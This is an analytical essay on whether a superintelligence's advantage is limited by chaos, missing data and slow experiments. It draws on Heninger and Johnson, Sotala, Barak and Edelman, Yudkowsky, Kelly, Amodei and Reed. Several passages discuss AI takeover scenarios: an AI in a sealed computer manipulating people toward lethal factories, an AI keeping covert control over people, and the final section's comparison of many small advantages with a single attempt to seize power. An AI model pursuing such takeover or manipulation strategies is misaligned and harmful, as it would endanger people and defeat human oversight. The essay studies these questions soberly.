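Critics reply that similar reasoning would wrongly imply that people cannot achieve anything complicated, since chaos is common and human plans also depend on predictions. People landed on the Moon, for example, because spacecraft follow predictable paths and engineers can correct small errors on the way.

Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave a superintelligence plenty of room to outdo people, so this objection works only against a stronger claim than theirs. To show that a superintelligence would have only a small practical advantage, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, and that no plan can avoid the unpredictable parts. Nobody has shown either, and the first is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science will keep advancing.

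In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The size of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy both restrict human intelligence, and neither depends on how predictable the world is. What people can predict also depends on their tools. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology, and by 2015 a computer model could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends could.

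Sotala suggests that a superintelligence could forecast better partly by considering more causes at once. People's mental simulations typically include about three causes and six steps. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to forecast how Poland's economy would change after socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from less than 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A system that could track hundreds of causes might include the government's reluctance, and could correct its model after each mistake.

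However, a larger simulation has more quantities to estimate, and in the Fragile Families Challenge, models given thousands of facts about each child predicted outcomes only a little better than a model given four. Some decisive facts are also unknowable in advance. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the 20th century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. If each conception had an even chance of producing a boy, the chance of three boys was one in eight, and no forecaster at the time could have known why the sex of these three children would matter.

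Even so, the consequences of a surprise may be easier to predict than the surprise. Sotala cites the argument that good forecasters could not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but could have estimated afterwards how likely the Taliban were to hand over Osama bin Laden. An agent that reacts faster and better than its rivals could therefore gain an advantage from events it did not foresee.

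### Long plans

AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. In it, an AI in a sealed computer says something that slightly changes your tone of voice when you speak to the next person. This starts a chain of events that ends with microscopic factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this ridiculous, because something unpredictable would interrupt the chain.

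If a plan depends on 20 steps and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the plan has about a 12% chance of success. If the agent can see whether each step has worked and retry it once after a failure, each step's chance rises to 99% and the plan's to about 82%. The agent in the story needs extraordinary foresight mainly because it can't correct anything after its first move.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue more broadly that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, until even the best are no better than a rule of thumb and extra intelligence is of little use for long-range planning. They therefore expect AI to have a larger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

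Barak and Edelman use army test scores of Swedish men to argue that processing information quickly isn't the key to leadership. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of large companies and 0.6 for mayors. If speed were the key, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

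The scores have other possible explanations. Companies may accept a slightly less intelligent chief executive who is more charismatic, as AI Impacts points out. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at those with 250 or more, which is consistent with intelligence being useful in the job. And differences among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

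Barak and Edelman say their claims are more likely true than false, but not proven. One reader objected that an AI would need only one successful long-range strategy, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Heninger and Johnson agree that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubt that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

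### What three pictures of an apple can show

People also disagree about how much an agent could learn from the observations it already has. In the short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a civilisation of very intelligent people receives a picture of about 4.2 million bits, encoded in the flickering of stars. Similar pictures follow every ten years, and after the first few, the people have worked out much of the physics of the world that sent them.

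Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one. He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of information, since each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But he argues that people wrongly assume this limit is close to what they can manage themselves.

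A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits would contain no information about gravity. The first frames might show that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall, but frame 21 would add little to the first 20.

Suppose the webcam shows two 100-gram apples falling half a metre apart. In ten seconds, gravity would pull each apple about a billionth of a metre towards the other. (The physicist's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) No webcam could detect this movement, so the apples would seem not to attract each other. Even a gentle breeze would push them several billion times harder than their mutual gravity. To explain their fall by the attraction of masses, the observer would have to assume an enormous unseen object below them.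 A constant downward force, or a camera inside an accelerating spaceship, would explain the same pictures more simply.

In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. Astronomers using telescopes found a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which became part of the evidence favouring Einstein's theory over Newton's. Cleverer analysis of the apple pictures could not replace either observation. The physicist's own example pictures of an apple and grass were computer-generated, and neither theory of gravity was used to make them.

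A commenter responded that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, so a superintelligence could reasonably keep both as candidates. That is compatible with the physicist's argument. Suppose an agent initially considers Newton's theory nine times as likely as Einstein's. Both theories predict practically the same pictures of a falling apple, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at nine to one whether the agent sees three frames or three million. Yudkowsky may be right that the agent would think of Einstein's theory, but the agent would need another kind of observation to find out whether the theory was true.

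### Experiments and waiting

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading existing research and thinking about it. Scientists need new experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to respond. He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

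That last claim goes too far, because people sometimes miss what existing data show. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks major biological discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

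Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and mixing compounds doesn't change their effects. Checking them one by one could take 1,023 tests. A cleverer researcher numbers them from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and tests ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each digit of the right compound's number is 1 if the corresponding mixture kills the bacterium and 0 if it doesn't.

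No design can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests can give only 512 different sets of results. The researcher can run all ten at once, but if the bacteria take three days to grow, even a superintelligence has to wait three days for the results.

Amodei lists five things that can limit the benefit of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, chaos and complexity, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these over time, for example by designing faster experiments or speeding up construction of a larger particle accelerator. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* adds that problems such as the structure of American healthcare persist because of a lack of political will, which more intelligence may not fix.

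A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stop improving at about the level of the best people. Amodei does expect further improvement but thinks these limits would reduce its effect, though nobody has measured by how much.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar argument to AI that improves itself inside a data centre. He argues that models become good at tasks they can practise, but that for most kinds of work the internet contains descriptions and advice and no record of people doing the work step by step. Learning more from each example doesn't help a model when the relevant examples don't exist. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

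Reed also doubts that simulations could supply the missing information, because people's reactions to a new product don't exist until someone offers it to them. He spends weeks preparing for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and his plan is useless within about five minutes. An isolated AI might likewise keep getting better at its own tests without improving at the real task.

Sotala had expected AI to learn much about people from the conversations they record online. A model can test its predictions on such records, but the records don't show how people would have replied to a different message. Reed presents his argument as partly a guess, and he does not think superintelligence is impossible. He expects it to require wide use in the real economy, which would make it slower to arrive and harder to develop in secret.

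### Acting well without a good forecast

An agent with a goal doesn't always need to know what will happen. Suppose a courier has to cross a mountain range, and there is a 50% chance that snow has blocked the pass. The pass takes two hours if it is open. If it is blocked, the courier has to turn back and use the valley road, for a total of seven hours. Going straight to the valley road takes four hours.

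| What the courier does | Hours if the pass is open | Hours if it is blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the pass and hopes | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Takes the valley road, which is always open | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Checks a camera at the pass before leaving | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sends a drone to look and waits for the result | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Takes a side road from which both routes are still possible | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
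| Follows a snowplough | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The camera makes the forecast perfect, but someone has to pay for it and maintain it. The drone flight is a small experiment that takes half an hour and requires buying a drone. A new weather satellite or a bigger particle accelerator involves the same choice on a larger scale, and may take years to build.

The valley road works whether the pass is open or closed, but it wastes two hours when the pass is open. Engineers make a similar tradeoff when they make a building strong enough to survive an earthquake, because they can't predict when one will happen. Sometimes no plan works in every situation. In Fog of War chess, for example, a player with a king and rook may have no sequence of moves that works against every possible position of the enemy king.

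Taking the side road lets the courier delay the decision until the pass is visible. Similarly, a country preparing for an epidemic might keep a factory ready to make vaccines against many viruses, so that it doesn't have to guess which one will spread. It then has to maintain equipment that may stand idle for years. Keeping options open helps only if the missing fact becomes known while there is still time to act on it.

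The courier is faster on average with the snowplough than with the camera, even though the camera shows everything relevant, because even a perfect forecast doesn't clear a blocked road. Controlling an outcome can therefore be worth more than predicting it, if the agent has the means to control it and the time saved is worth more than the plough costs.

An agent can control some chaotic systems without predicting their motion. A double pendulum, made of one rod hanging from another, swings unpredictably, but rapidly vibrating its pivot can hold it upright. For a single pendulum 20 cm long whose pivot moves 1 cm above and below its middle position, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The vibration needs a constant supply of energy.

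Frequent correction can also replace precise measurement. Suppose a machine could measure a pinball after every bounce and push it back to within 0.1 millimetres of the planned path. Even if errors grew fivefold with each bounce, the ball would stay within about half a millimetre of the path for the whole game. But the machine would need to reach the ball after every bounce, and the ball would soon leave the path if the corrections stopped. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can influence somewhat by seeding clouds, but only with daily adjustments.

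Another approach is to make the world simpler. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to prefer less chaotic surroundings, and notes that planned forests and cities tend to be less complex than those that develop without a plan. This has drawbacks too. A forest with only one kind of tree is easier to manage, but a single pest can destroy it.

People are harder to control than pendulums because they can notice the attempt and respond. They can break off contact or choose their actions at random, as a good poker player does. An agent that wanted lasting control over someone would therefore need continued access to them, which would give others more chances to detect it.

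### A small advantage used many times

Even if missing information left a superintelligence only slightly better than people at some task, that edge could matter a great deal over many attempts. In poker, a small edge shows up in a player's average results over thousands of hands. An edge matters even more when winnings carry over from one contest to the next. Suppose a newcomer with 10 chips bets against an opponent with 150 until one of them has all 160. If the newcomer bets everything each time, it has to win four bets in a row.

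| Newcomer's chance of winning each bet | Chance of getting all the chips by betting everything each time | Chance of getting all the chips by betting one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 51% | 7% | 33% |
| 55% | 9% | 87% |

When the bets are large, a 55% chance of winning each one is barely better for the newcomer than a 50% chance. But the same advantage makes the newcomer the clear favourite when the bets are small, because it can lose many of them and still win in the end. An AI slightly better than its rivals might do well over thousands of trades or business decisions, while a single attempt to seize power would depend much more on luck.

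This assumes that the bets are independent and that the opponent keeps playing. If the AI bases every bet on the same mistaken belief, a thousand small bets may carry as much risk as one large one. An opponent that keeps losing may also stop trading with the AI or shut it down. If any single failure would end the attempt, more rounds lower the AI's chance of success. With a 95% chance of success each time, it would get through 20 rounds only 36% of the time.

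The AI tools that Barak and Edelman expect people to have could also matter, even if they did not make people equal to a superintelligence. In the table, lowering the newcomer's chance of winning each bet from 55% to 51% lowers its chance of taking everything from 87% to 33%.
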